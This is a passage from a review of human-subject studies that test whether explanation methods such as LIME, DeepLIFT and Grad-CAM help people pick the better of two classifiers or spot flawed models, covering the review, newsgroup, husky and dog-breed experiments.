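The score of 0.24 is stronger evidence, but it comes from only 50 answers. If all of these were confident, 31 were correct. People who were only guessing would do at least this well about 6% of the time. With seven real methods and two kinds of abstract, there were 14 chances to get such a score by guessing, so one would not be surprising.

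However, DeepLIFT's score of 0.22 makes luck less likely. The two methods mark much the same fragments, so their results can be pooled as answers to similar questions. Together, they give about 61 or 62 correct choices out of 100, and guessing would do at least that well less than 2% of the time. But this calculation uses the best pair of results, chosen after the fact. The graduates probably did notice something, but more answers are needed to confirm the effect.

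A plausible reason they could is that the weak model learned computer science only from papers on computational linguistics, so it never learned the vocabulary of, say, computer networks. In a paper on networks, the good model might mark "routing protocol" and the weak one "a large set of". Someone who knows the field would easily see that the first is a better reason to call the paper computer science. The explanations of an underfitting sentiment classifier may not differ so obviously from those of a good one.

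### Preferences that have little to do with the model

Participants also judged explanations by features that are weak indicators of a model's quality. When two explanations were about equally sensible, they preferred the one with more pieces of evidence and called the model behind it more reasonable.

This preference may explain the poor results of the decision trees. The tree for the better model usually relied on a few highly relevant fragments, so it gave participants less to look at than the tree for the weak model. On average, the trees showed 2.00 fragments per explanation for reviews and 1.77 for abstracts. On abstracts that both models had classified correctly, the trees scored -0.22. If everyone was confident, this means participants picked the better model 39% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing.

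Some participants also said they penalised oddly cut fragments. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni give the example "algorithm. In this paper, we", which joins the end of one sentence to the start of the next. Such a fragment can come from a good model, because the network's filters slide across full stops like any other part of the text. Readers who take the cut as a sign of poor reasoning are therefore judging the display rather than the model.

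Other surface features can have a similar effect. Schuff and Jacovi (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, found that word length influenced how important crowd workers thought a word was, even though the highlighting showed its importance directly.

These preferences can bias a comparison of two models as well as add noise. If the good model regularly produces shorter lists or stranger cuts than the weak one, the preferences push people towards the wrong choice. They mostly cancel out when both models produce equally long lists and similar cuts.

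### The same methods on two other tasks

Two further tasks in the experiment show that participants could get information from the highlighted words. Both used only the well-trained classifier for each dataset.

One task tested whether evidence conveys the predicted class. Participants saw up to three pieces of evidence, but not the text itself, and guessed which class the text belonged to. The model's confidence was above 0.9 for each prediction. An answer earned a positive score if it matched the model's prediction, even when that prediction was wrong.

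The other task tested whether explanations help people check uncertain predictions, where the model's confidence was below 0.7. Participants saw the predicted class, the probability of each class, and the strongest evidence and counter-evidence, but again not the text. They had to guess the true class and could not answer "no preference".

For the reviews, the average scores were as follows:

| Method | Picking the better model | Guessing the predicted class | Checking a right prediction | Checking a wrong prediction |
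|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.53 | -0.43 |
| Random fragments | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.54 | -0.55 |
| LIME | -0.02 | 0.69 | 0.50 | -0.45 |
| LRP, words | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.50 | -0.54 |
| LRP, fragments | -0.07 | 0.26 | 0.60 | -0.43 |
| DeepLIFT, words | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.47 | -0.53 |
| DeepLIFT, fragments | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.59 | -0.49 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.51 | -0.42 |
| Decision trees | -0.05 | 0.64 | 0.60 | -0.40 |

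#### Guessing the predicted class

LIME conveyed the predicted class best, scoring 0.69 on the reviews and 0.70 on the abstracts. If everyone was confident, about 85% of the guesses matched the prediction. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni attribute this result to the way LIME tests words by removing them. If the model is accurate, a word whose removal greatly lowers the probability of a class is usually related to that class in meaning.

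Carelessness therefore probably doesn't explain why the crowd workers failed to find the underfitting model. Workers from the same marketplace could work out a prediction from three words, with a kappa of 0.37 (ignoring confidence), compared with 0.05 for choosing between models. Later research also suggests that crowd workers can handle this kind of material. In *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (2024), crowd workers and experts agreed on 86% of the film review tasks and 93% of the news tasks.

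LIME's scores may differ between the two tasks because words that help a reader guess a class don't necessarily help them choose between two models. If LIME finds "great" for both models when they predict a positive review, the reader can easily guess both predictions, but the models look equally reasonable. To choose between them, the reader needs one model's words to be better than the other's. This explanation is a guess, because nobody measured how well LIME's words convey the underfitting model's predictions.

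Evidence that conveys a prediction can also make a wrong prediction look right. LIME still scored 0.64 on reviews that the good model confidently misclassified, so most people would have made the same mistake as the model if they saw only the words LIME selected. Such evidence is useful for understanding why the model made an error, but not for noticing the error in the first place.

LRP and DeepLIFT showed the opposite pattern on the abstracts. They were the only methods that revealed the weak model reasonably well, but with fragments they scored just 0.44 and 0.38 at conveying the predicted class. Random fragments scored 0.29, since a few words from any part of an abstract often reveal its field. So a method's success at conveying predictions does not reliably indicate whether it will reveal a weak model.

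#### Checking uncertain predictions

The explanations rarely helped people correct a wrong prediction. On the reviews, every method scored between -0.40 and -0.55 when the model was wrong, and the real methods did about as well as the random baselines. Even the best score, -0.40 for the decision trees, would mean only 30% of the answers were correct if everyone was confident.

When the model was right, the scores were between 0.47 and 0.60, again with little difference between real and random evidence. The simplest explanation is that participants mostly accepted the prediction on the screen. Someone who always accepted it confidently would score 1 when the model was right and -1 when it was wrong. Participants also agreed with each other much more often than on the other tasks, with a kappa of 0.50 ignoring confidence, as one would expect if they were following the same prediction.

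In one exception, the model gave a computer science abstract a probability of 0.48 for physics and 0.07 for computer science. LRP marked "armed bandit settings with", "the Wasserstein distance" and "derive policy gradients" as evidence for physics. Policy gradients and bandit problems are machine learning topics, and the participant confidently chose computer science despite its low probability.

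This is close to how explanations are supposed to help, since a person saw unreasonable evidence and overruled the model. But the person had to know what a policy gradient is, and the evidence also has to look unreasonable. In another example, the model classified a computer science abstract about adapting vectors to artificial intelligence as mathematics. LRP marked "replaced by a lattice" and "a linear" as evidence for mathematics, and a mathematician would have no reason to find those words suspicious.

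### What the experiment could have missed

The failure on the reviews rules out a large effect but not a small one. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni don't report margins of error, but they can be estimated by treating every answer as confident. Grad-CAM-Text's score of 0.07 then corresponds to 53.5% correct out of 300 choices, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 59%.

The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference from a random baseline if people using a method picked the better model about 61% of the time. It could easily have missed a method that raised the rate to 55%. The results for the abstracts are even less certain. With 50 answers for each method and type of prediction, people had to be right about 70% of the time for the experiment to reliably distinguish their answers from pure guessing.

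A small effect could still matter if users combined many examples. Suppose a person picks the better model 53.5% of the time on a single review, compares many reviews, and chooses the model they preferred more often. If the judgements are independent, they would need about 145 reviews to choose correctly 80% of the time. At 62%, the best rate for the abstracts, they would need about a dozen. The experiment scored each text separately, so it doesn't show whether people can build up an impression of a model in this way.

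The underfitting was also fairly mild, since the weak model's macro-F1 was only nine points below the good one's. A network that had hardly learned anything would probably mark stranger words, and people might recognise it easily. But they would need explanations less, because such a model would make obvious mistakes on almost every page of reviews. The experiment included only one underfitting network, at one stage of its training, so it doesn't show how bad a model must be before lay users notice.

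It is tempting to conclude from the two datasets that narrow training is easier to see than underfitting. But the datasets differed in several other ways as well:

| | Reviews | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Fault of the weak model | Underfitting | Narrow training topics |
| Macro-F1, good and weak model | 0.90 and 0.81 | 0.94 and 0.85 |
| Classes | Positive, negative | Computer science, mathematics, physics |
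| Participants | Crowd workers | Graduates in related subjects |
| Answers per question | Three | One |

The gap in macro-F1 was the same, so it can't explain the difference in results, but the subject matter might. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni expect single keywords to be enough to classify most abstracts, whereas many reviews mention both good and bad points that a classifier has to weigh. In a list of three fragments, a wrong weighting is harder to spot than a wrong keyword. The graduates' knowledge might also have helped, as it did with the policy gradients.

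Two additional conditions would distinguish between these possible reasons. Crowd workers could compare a good review classifier with one trained on a single type of product, and graduates could compare a good classifier of abstracts with an underfitting one. If the crowd workers succeeded and the graduates failed, the type of fault would be the likely reason. If the results were reversed, the participants or the material would be the more likely reason.

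### Tests with newer models

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the review experiment with a newer type of classifier. Most text classifiers since 2019 have used transformers, networks that learn about language from large amounts of text before being trained on a particular task. A single epoch of training on the task may bring such a network close to its best accuracy, so a replication would probably need another way to make the weak model.

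González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) ran the closest later test in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*. They used three versions of the transformer BERT, which answered questions by selecting words from a Wikipedia passage. One model was good, and a mediocre one performed about 20 points worse. They trained the third to follow a silly rule, which was to select the first occurrence in the passage of the question's last word. They included the mediocre model because people may find it harder to choose the better model when the difference is less obvious.

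In a separate task, crowd workers had to predict the answers of a rule-following model. Without explanations, only 16% of their predictions matched the model's answers, although they saw the actual answer after every question. With highlighted words, this rose to 58% or 69%, depending on the explanation method. So highlighting can help lay users understand a model that behaves in a visibly strange way, but the underfitting review classifier may not have behaved that way.

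González and colleagues describe the 2019 experiment differently, saying that its weak models clearly diverged from human intuition. This may be true of the model trained on narrow topics, but it is doubtful for the underfitting one, because the crowd workers' answers don't suggest that they found its evidence any stranger than the good model's.

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, also asked people to choose between a good and a weak model, this time with images. The good model detected buses and trains. They trained the weak one on pictures of cars, vans and trucks labelled as buses or trains, so it learned to detect the wrong vehicles. The participants had experience with machine learning and first studied 32 example images with both models' predictions. They then decided which model to deploy in different situations and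 which was more likely to be right about particular images.

Without any explanations, they answered 67.8% of these questions correctly. With highlighted image regions, the figure ranged from 48.9% to 80.0% depending on the method and on when participants saw the highlighting, but none of the differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even with artificial highlighting that followed simple rules and was meant to give away the answer, participants answered only 75.6% correctly. Im and colleagues note that their sample was too small to detect slight improvements.

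The artificial highlighting did help people describe the fault. Of those who saw it, 41.7% mentioned that one model reacted to cars or other vehicles, compared with 16.7% of those who saw no explanations. So people can learn something true about a weak model from an explanation without making much better choices. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni asked only for a choice and a confidence level, so we can't tell from their scores whether any of the crowd workers noticed something similar.

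Other research on transformers has mostly tested how well explanations convey a class. In *Evaluating self-attention interpretability through human-grounded experimental protocol* (2023), three explanation methods, including LIME, helped people to label texts, and a new method based on the inner workings of transformers did so significantly better than a random baseline. These results extend LIME's success at conveying predictions to newer models. The study didn't test whether people could tell a good transformer from a badly trained one, and the 2019 results show that a method can be very good at conveying predictions but no better than chance at helping people tell good models from bad ones.

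## Studies in which people did choose the better model

The best evidence for the claim comes from two 2016 studies in which crowd workers favoured the better of two models. One compared text classifiers and the other compared image networks. Both recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, as the later review experiment did, so the kind of participant probably doesn't explain why that experiment's results differ.

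### Christian and atheist texts

The weak model in the text study was the newsgroup classifier from the introduction, which relied on "Posting" and other words from message headers. For the better model, Ribeiro and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on the messages after removing many of the features that don't generalise. They then collected 819 web pages about Christianity and 819 about atheism to test each classifier outside the newsgroups.

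| Training messages | Accuracy on held-out newsgroup messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who relied on the ordinary test score would choose the classifier trained on the original messages, which did only seven points better than guessing on the web pages. The classifier trained on the cleaned messages did better, but it still misclassified almost a third of the pages, so the workers who chose it picked the better of two poor models.

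Each worker saw six documents, with the two classifiers' explanations side by side. An explanation listed up to six words, with a bar showing each word's weight and a colour showing the class it counted towards. The workers weren't machine-learning experts but had a basic knowledge of religion. They chose the classifier they expected to perform better in the real world, and gave a reason.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran four versions of the study with 100 workers each. They generated the explanations with either LIME or a simpler greedy method, which deletes the most influential words one at a time until the prediction changes. They chose the six documents either at random or with a procedure called submodular pick.

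Workers were good at identifying the better classifier in all four versions. They did better with LIME than with the greedy method, and much better with submodular pick than with random documents. These results are unlikely to be luck, because 100 people guessing would reach 60% correct less than 3% of the time.

Most workers said that one classifier clearly used more meaningful words and that this was critical to their choice, although a few were confused and chose arbitrarily. This is direct evidence for step 3 of the argument, that lay users can recognise unreasonable evidence. The later review experiment didn't ask people for their reasons.

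There is also some evidence for step 2. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers simple enough that they knew which words mattered, at most ten for any text. LIME found over 90% of those words. The greedy method did much worse on some of these classifiers, because deleting a single word often didn't change the prediction. But workers did well with it on the newsgroup messages, probably because the header words were conspicuous enough for even a less faithful method to reveal them.

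### How submodular pick chooses documents

People have time for only a few explanations, so it matters which ones they see. Submodular pick looks for a small set of documents whose explanations together show as many of the model's important words as possible.

It starts with a table that has a row for each document and a column for each word. The entry W(i, j) is the size of word j's weight in the explanation of document i, ignoring whether the word counts for or against the class. It is 0 if the explanation doesn't include the word. The importance of word j is

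I(j) = √(W(1, j) + W(2, j) + … + W(n, j))

where n is the number of documents. A word that helps to explain many predictions is therefore more important than one that helps to explain a few. The value of a set of documents is the total importance of all the words in their explanations, with each word counted only once.

Here is an invented example with five documents. To keep it simple, every weight is 1 or 0. "Jones" is the name of someone who posts often.

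| | "Posting" | "Host" | "God" | "Bible" | "Jones" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Document 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Document 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Document 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Document 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Importance** | **2** | **1.41** | **1.41** | **1** | **1** |

Suppose a worker will look at two documents. Document 2 has the highest value, 2 + 1.41 + 1.41, or about 4.83, so the procedure takes it first. Documents 1, 3 and 5 would now add nothing, because the worker has already seen all their words. Document 4 adds 2, so the procedure takes it next. The two documents show all five words and have a value of 6.83. Two documents chosen at random would have a value of 4.78 on average, and this is the only one of the ten possible pairs that shows every word.

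Finding the best possible set of documents takes too long in a large collection, so the procedure picks the best next document each time. The resulting set always has at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. To compare two classifiers, Ribeiro and colleagues changed the procedure slightly so that it alternated between explanations from each one.

A random selection can easily miss a fault that submodular pick would show. If "Posting" was as common in the documents available for the study as in the training messages (22%), six random documents would all lack it about 23% of the time (0.78⁶). Workers shown those documents would have to notice other header words or names instead. On average, only one or two of the six documents would contain "Posting", and a worker who saw it once might dismiss it as a quirk. Submodular pick favours words like "Posting" because it gives high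 importance to words that the classifier uses in many messages.

The procedure would probably help less with underfitting, because no selection of explanations can show the phrases that a model has failed to learn.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested submodular pick with simulated users, on reviews of books and DVDs. They added ten artificial features to the data. In the training and validation reviews, each feature appeared in 10% of one class and 20% of the other, but in the test reviews it was equally common in both. They trained pairs of classifiers with nearly identical validation accuracy but a gap of at least five percentage points on the test reviews. The simulated user distrusted every artificial feature that appeared in the explanations, and chose the classifier with fewer predictions that depended on those features. The user chose the better classifier most often with LIME and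 submodular pick, whose advantage over LIME with randomly chosen reviews was especially large when the user saw only a few reviews.

So explanations of review classifiers can contain enough information to identify the better one, at least when the fault is reliance on spurious features. But the simulated user recognised every artificial feature. The simulation therefore assumes that step 3 succeeds, which is the step real people might fail at.

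### Two image networks

The image study, in *Grad-CAM*, compared VGG-16 with AlexNet, an older network with fewer layers. The researchers trained both further on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs of everyday objects and animals. They measured performance by mean average precision (mAP). For each category, the photographs are ranked by the network's confidence that they contain the object. Average precision is high when the photographs that do contain it are near the top, and mAP is the mean over all categories. VGG-16 scored 79.09 and AlexNet 69.20.

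Fifty-four crowd workers saw one explanation from each network for the same photograph, and the object's name. The researchers used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so workers couldn't judge by the predictions. They also varied which network appeared first. Workers rated the networks as equally reliable (0), or one as slightly (1 point) or clearly (2 points) more reliable, with negative scores when they favoured AlexNet.

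The explanations came from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation works backwards from the network's score for the object to find the pixels that would raise that score. It discards negative values at each layer, which produces a detailed picture of outlines and textures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this picture by the heat map from ordinary Grad-CAM, which shows roughly where the evidence for the object is. This fades the detail outside those areas.

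VGG-16 received an average rating of 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. An average of 1.00 would result if participants always rated VGG-16 slightly more reliable, or if they rated it clearly more reliable three quarters of the time and AlexNet clearly more reliable the rest of the time. The paper doesn't report the spread of the ratings or a margin of error, so the difference of 0.27 between the methods could be partly chance. Still, both averages are well above the 0 that guessing would produce.

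### Whether workers rewarded sharper pictures

However, workers may have preferred whichever picture looked better. Someone who has never heard of a neural network could easily call one model reliable because its picture shows a crisp outline of a dog, and another unreliable because its picture is noisy. Their rating would then be weak evidence of which features the network had learned to use.

Another test in the same paper gives some support to this objection. The researchers took photographs with exactly two kinds of object, such as a cat and a dog, made an explanation for one of them, and asked 43 workers which object it depicted. Workers answered correctly 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, but only 44.44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation. The short version of *Grad-CAM* says they had just two options, so guessing would have given about 50%. Guided Backpropagation didn't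 show people which object the explanation was about, but VGG-16 still led by 1.00 in the reliability ratings that used this method. Workers may have based those ratings on something else in the pictures.

The researchers considered pictures from Deconvolution, an older method of the same kind, less pleasing than those from Guided Backpropagation. Workers still identified the object more often with Deconvolution, 53.33% of the time.

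#### What happens when the network forgets everything

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained image network's learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and continuing until none were left.

Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods in the reliability study, produced almost the same pictures throughout. The pictures from the plain gradient, which shows how much each pixel affects the score without discarding negative values, changed. Ordinary Grad-CAM's pictures also changed, so it passed the test, but the workers in the reliability study never rated it.

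In a further test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise them. The networks got over 95% of the shuffled labels right but did no better than guessing on new images. For a network trained this way on handwritten digits, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant, which a viewer could take as evidence of a sound model.

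Adebayo and colleagues compare the pictures to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces sharp changes of brightness in an image. It uses no trained model, yet its output looks strikingly similar to some of these explanations. They warn that because the outlines coincide with the object the network named, an observer may mistake them for the network's reasons. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the two guided methods "essentially edge detectors".

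But this can't fully explain the workers' ratings. If the pictures depended only on the photograph, VGG-16 and AlexNet would have produced identical ones, and the average rating would have been close to 0. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an explanation can be unaffected by what a network has learned and still depend on its architecture, meaning the number, size and arrangement of its layers. AlexNet's first layer processes patches of 11 by 11 pixels, spaced four pixels apart, while VGG-16's processes patches of 3 by 3, spaced one pixel apart. VGG-16 might therefore give finer outlines even before any training.

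The heat map in Guided Grad-CAM is less likely to cause a difference in sharpness, since the researchers describe it as a coarse 14 by 14 grid for both networks.

#### Replies to the test

Later papers disagree about how far to trust this result. A review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), accepts it and concludes that such methods can't effectively help users understand a model's behaviour. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the comparison between trained and randomised networks needs to rule out confounding factors. On tasks designed to do so, Guided Backpropagation did as well as ordinary backpropagation. A photograph of one bird against a plain sky, for example, could confound the comparison. Almost any method would outline the bird, so similar pictures from the two networks wouldn't prove that the method is insensitive to the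 network.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods which leave the gradients unmodified produce different explanations when an image network's weights are randomised. Guided Backpropagation modifies the gradients by discarding negative values. DeepLIFT was among the methods whose explanations changed, but it was also one of the methods with which crowd workers failed to identify the underfitting review classifier. If DeepLIFT responds to a text classifier's weights in the same way, something other than insensitivity to the weights caused that failure.

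The 2018 tests also used different networks from the ones that the workers compared. Adebayo and colleagues tested Inception v3, an image network with a different design, and some small networks for pictures of digits and clothes. In the reliability study, the explanations from Guided Backpropagation also depended at least partly on the networks. The *Grad-CAM* researchers covered one patch of a photograph at a time and measured how much the score for the object changed. The ranking of patches by this measure had a correlation of 0.168 with the ranking by Guided Backpropagation and 0.261 with that by Guided Grad-CAM. These correlations are low, and an edge detector might also have a correlation above zero, because a patch with part of an animal in it has more edges than a patch of sky and usually affects the score more.

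The objection is therefore plausible but unproven. One test would be to ask workers the same question about VGG-16 and AlexNet with random weights. If they still rated VGG-16 one point higher, the original result would reflect the architecture rather than what the networks had learned. Another would be to compare two copies of VGG-16, one of them badly trained, so that the architecture couldn't affect the ratings.

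Even if workers favoured the sharper explanations, they chose correctly, since VGG-16 was the better network. Sharpness would be a useful clue whenever the better network also produces sharper explanations, but it could mislead people comparing a badly trained VGG-16 with a well-trained AlexNet. It also would not help people compare two models of the same design, as in the review experiment.

### Why the review experiment came out differently

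The two successful studies differ from Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's test of the underfitting review classifier in at least five ways:

| | Newsgroup study | Image study | Review experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw of the weak model | Reliance on spurious features | Weaker architecture | Underfitting |
| Oddness of its evidence | High, with words unrelated to religion | Unclear, but the pictures may have been less sharp | Probably low, with many of the same words as the good model |
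| Examples before each answer | Six documents | One photograph | One review |
| Question | Which will perform best in the real world? | Which is more reliable? | Which is more reasonable? |
| Random marks as a baseline | No | No | Yes |

The performance gap between the models does not obviously explain why people succeeded in two studies and failed completely in the other. On new web pages, the newsgroup classifiers were 11.7 percentage points apart. The image networks were 9.9 points of mAP apart, and the review classifiers were nine points of macro-F1 apart. These measures aren't equivalent, but the gaps are similar.

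The explanation method can't be the whole reason either, because LIME helped workers choose the better newsgroup classifier, but its average score with the review classifiers was slightly below zero.

#### The flaw and its visibility

The most likely reason is the type of flaw and how odd it made the evidence look. A worker can see that "Posting" and "Host" are bad reasons to call a message atheist without knowing what a good classifier would use instead. The workers' own reasons support this, since most mentioned the meaning of the words. In the review experiment, by contrast, workers barely agreed on which evidence was better, as one would expect if both classifiers marked similar words. The somewhat better results for abstracts also fit this explanation, since the narrowly trained model's evidence probably looked odd to people in the field.

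A spurious feature usually looks odd in an explanation, but it doesn't have to. The "verified buyer" model from the introduction relies on one that many people would find sensible, and gender can be a similar case. *Grad-CAM* describes a network trained to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The explanations showed that the network looked at faces and hairstyles. After the researchers added more female doctors and male nurses to the training data, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. However, the researchers found this flaw themselves, and a lay user might think it natural for a network to look at a person's face.

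#### The number of examples

Six documents give a worker more evidence than a single review, but more examples help mainly when each one already contains a visible clue, so the number of documents is probably not enough to explain the difference. Suppose someone judges six reviews independently, chooses the model they preferred more often and decides ties at random. If they judge 53.5% of single reviews correctly, the rate that corresponds to the best score in the review experiment, they would choose the better model about 57% of the time. If they judge 62% correctly, the best rate for the abstracts, this rises to about 72%.

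This calculation may underestimate the benefit, because people can notice patterns across documents. "Posting" looks much more suspicious the third time it appears than the first. But in the image study, people answered questions about one photograph at a time and the result was still clear, so people don't always need several examples.

The newsgroup study also gave workers more information about each example. It showed them up to six words per classifier, along with weights and counter-evidence, while the review experiment showed three pieces of evidence without weights or counter-evidence. The other two studies used only documents on which the classifiers agreed, but Ribeiro and colleagues don't mention doing this. If some predictions differed, workers could have judged by those as well as by the words.

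#### The question

The question "Which will perform best in the real world?" prompts people to imagine the classifier on other texts, and they can easily see that the word "Posting" would be useless on an ordinary web page. To answer "Which is more reasonable?", they need only judge the evidence on the screen. A worker could find two explanations equally reasonable and still think one classifier would perform better on other texts.

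Workers in the newsgroup study also had to choose a classifier, while people in the other two studies could say they saw no difference. A forced choice can reveal a faint preference that people would otherwise not report. But it can't help people choose correctly when the evidence looks the same for both models, so the wording and the answer options probably matter less than the flaw.

#### The random baseline

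The successful results don't look like luck, even without the missing baseline. Ribeiro and colleagues randomised the position of the classifiers, so guessing would be right half the time. In the image study, guessing would give an average rating of about 0. Random words or regions would give about the same figures as guessing, as they did in the review experiment.

Using random marks also couldn't resolve the objection about sharpness, because they would remove both the difference in appearance and any trace of what the networks had learned. Explanations from networks with random weights would therefore be a better baseline for the image study.

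None of the three studies varied these five differences one at a time. Ribeiro and colleagues varied the explanation method and the choice of documents, but always with the same flawed classifier. A useful next experiment would repeat their design, with six documents and the question about the real world, but use an underfitting classifier as the weak model. If workers still couldn't choose the better model, the number of examples and the wording of the question would be unlikely to explain the failure on the reviews.

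## Whether people reject a flawed model shown on its own

Outside the laboratory, people usually have only one model to judge. Staff at a shop deciding whether to buy a review classifier, for example, have no second set of highlighted words to compare with the first. Step 4 is then harder, because the evidence has to make them trust the model less, and refuse to use it if the evidence is bad enough.

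Most studies that showed people a flawed model on its own used one with a spurious feature or a gross defect. The closest to an underfitting model was a classifier of offensive tweets that researchers deliberately made too crude.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on only 20 photographs to tell wolves from huskies. They chose the photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour or pose.

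Twenty-seven graduate students saw ten of the classifier's predictions, eight of them correct. It had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. They then saw the same ten photographs with LIME explanations and answered the questions again. Three independent readers decided whether each answer mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue.

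| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is what step 4 predicts, and it is unlikely to be due to luck. If seven students stopped trusting the model and none started to, chance would produce such a one-sided change less than 2% of the time. However, at least one student named the background and still trusted the model, because 25 of the 27 students named it and 3 trusted the model.

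It is harder to say how much of the change came from the explanations, because every student answered first without them and then with them. The model's "wolf" predictions matched the presence of snow in all ten photographs, so some students might have found the pattern just by looking again. Being asked the same questions again may also have suggested to students that they had missed something. The study had no control group that saw the photographs twice without explanations, which would have shown how large this effect was. It also didn't include a good classifier, so we don't know whether the students would have become just as suspicious of one.

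Seventeen of the 27 students already distrusted the model from its predictions alone, before they saw any explanations, and two mistakes in ten predictions would be enough reason to distrust it.

All the participants had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, so they were not lay users. Ribeiro and his co-authors chose them because the task requires some familiarity with spurious correlations and generalisation. A person without that training might see the highlighted snow, note that wolves live in snowy places, and think the classifier was using a sensible cue.

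### Quality testers for a dog-breed classifier

The next study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), included a sound model for comparison. Its 54 participants acted as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. The researchers recruited them through a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported experience with machine learning, so most weren't lay users either.

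The classifier sorted photographs of dogs into ten breeds. Testers saw dogs of four breeds at a time, along with the predicted breeds and heat maps of the evidence. They said whether the model was ready for sale, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. The heat maps came from one of three methods: the plain gradient; SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over 50 noisy copies of the picture; or Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the picture.

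Testers judged the model in five conditions:

| Condition | Defect | Recommendation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model | None | Medians of 4, 4 and 3 for the three methods | Varied |
| Spurious backgrounds | A fixed background for each breed in training, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees or a highway for pugs | Medians of 2, 2 and 3 | Heat maps on unexpected parts |
| Random labels | Random breed labels in training | Medians of 1 or 2 | Wrong predictions |
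| Reset last layer | Random numbers in place of the final layer's learned weights | Clear rejection | Wrong predictions |
| Unfamiliar breeds | Photographs of breeds that were not in the training data | No recommendation | Wrong predictions |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people rely mainly on a model's predictions to decide whether it is defective, even when they are also shown heat maps. This is plainly true of the last three rows. With ten breeds, a model that has learned random labels should be right about one time in ten, and anyone who can recognise even one of the breeds will notice the errors. The testers had also read a short guide to the breeds. Adebayo and colleagues warn that the result may be specific to this task, and that people who know nothing about a subject might not be able to judge a model by its predictions.

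The row on spurious backgrounds matters more here, because the predictions gave little away. Testers saw dogs on the same backgrounds as in training, so most predictions were presumably right. The average ratings depended strongly on the type of heat map:

| Heat map | Sound model | Model that relies on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

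With the gradient and SmoothGrad, testers rated the flawed model at least 1.5 points lower than the sound one. With Integrated Gradients, they rated the flawed model slightly higher. For every method, a majority said the flawed model's heat maps didn't highlight the part of the image they expected.

Two of the three methods did better in this condition than the overall conclusion suggests. Adebayo et al. stress that some testers still recommended the flawed model, and that people rejected it less firmly than the models that made wrong predictions. But a drop of 1.5 points or more is large on a five-point scale.

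The photographs themselves, rather than the heat maps, may have caused part of the drop. To create the flaw, the researchers replaced the photographs' backgrounds, and testers may have reacted to odd images, such as a beagle in front of a canyon. No group rated the same photographs without heat maps, so the study can't show how much of the drop the heat maps caused.

The heat maps did show the flaw. For a related classifier of birds and dogs, the researchers compared heat maps from 15 methods with the map expected if the model used only the background. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity ranged from 0.78 to 0.98. Step 2 therefore held for this flaw, and the people who approved the model had the evidence on their screens.

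The heat maps did not reveal wrong training labels. The researchers mislabelled 10% of the training pictures and compared the heat maps for those pictures with the maps from a model that had learned the correct labels. The two looked much alike, with a similarity between 0.73 and 0.99, so a tester would have to rely on the predictions alone.

An underfitting model falls between these cases, since it makes more mistakes than a good model but is usually right. The underfitting review classifier is right 81% of the time, so it would get four out of four examples right about 43% of the time (0.81⁴). A tester who judged it only by a few predictions could easily approve it.

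### Flaws that testers did not know about

Quality testers may do better when they know what to look for. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studied this with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Thirty described themselves as machine learning researchers and 21 as practitioners, while 50 reported major familiarity with machine learning, 47 limited familiarity and 52 none. About a quarter were clearly lay users, but the published medians combine all the participants.

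The researchers planted one of three flaws in the training pictures for a single class: a small text tag, a distinctive pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. The tag for a classifier that estimates age from hand X-rays, for example, was a hospital's name, which appeared only on pictures of children before puberty.

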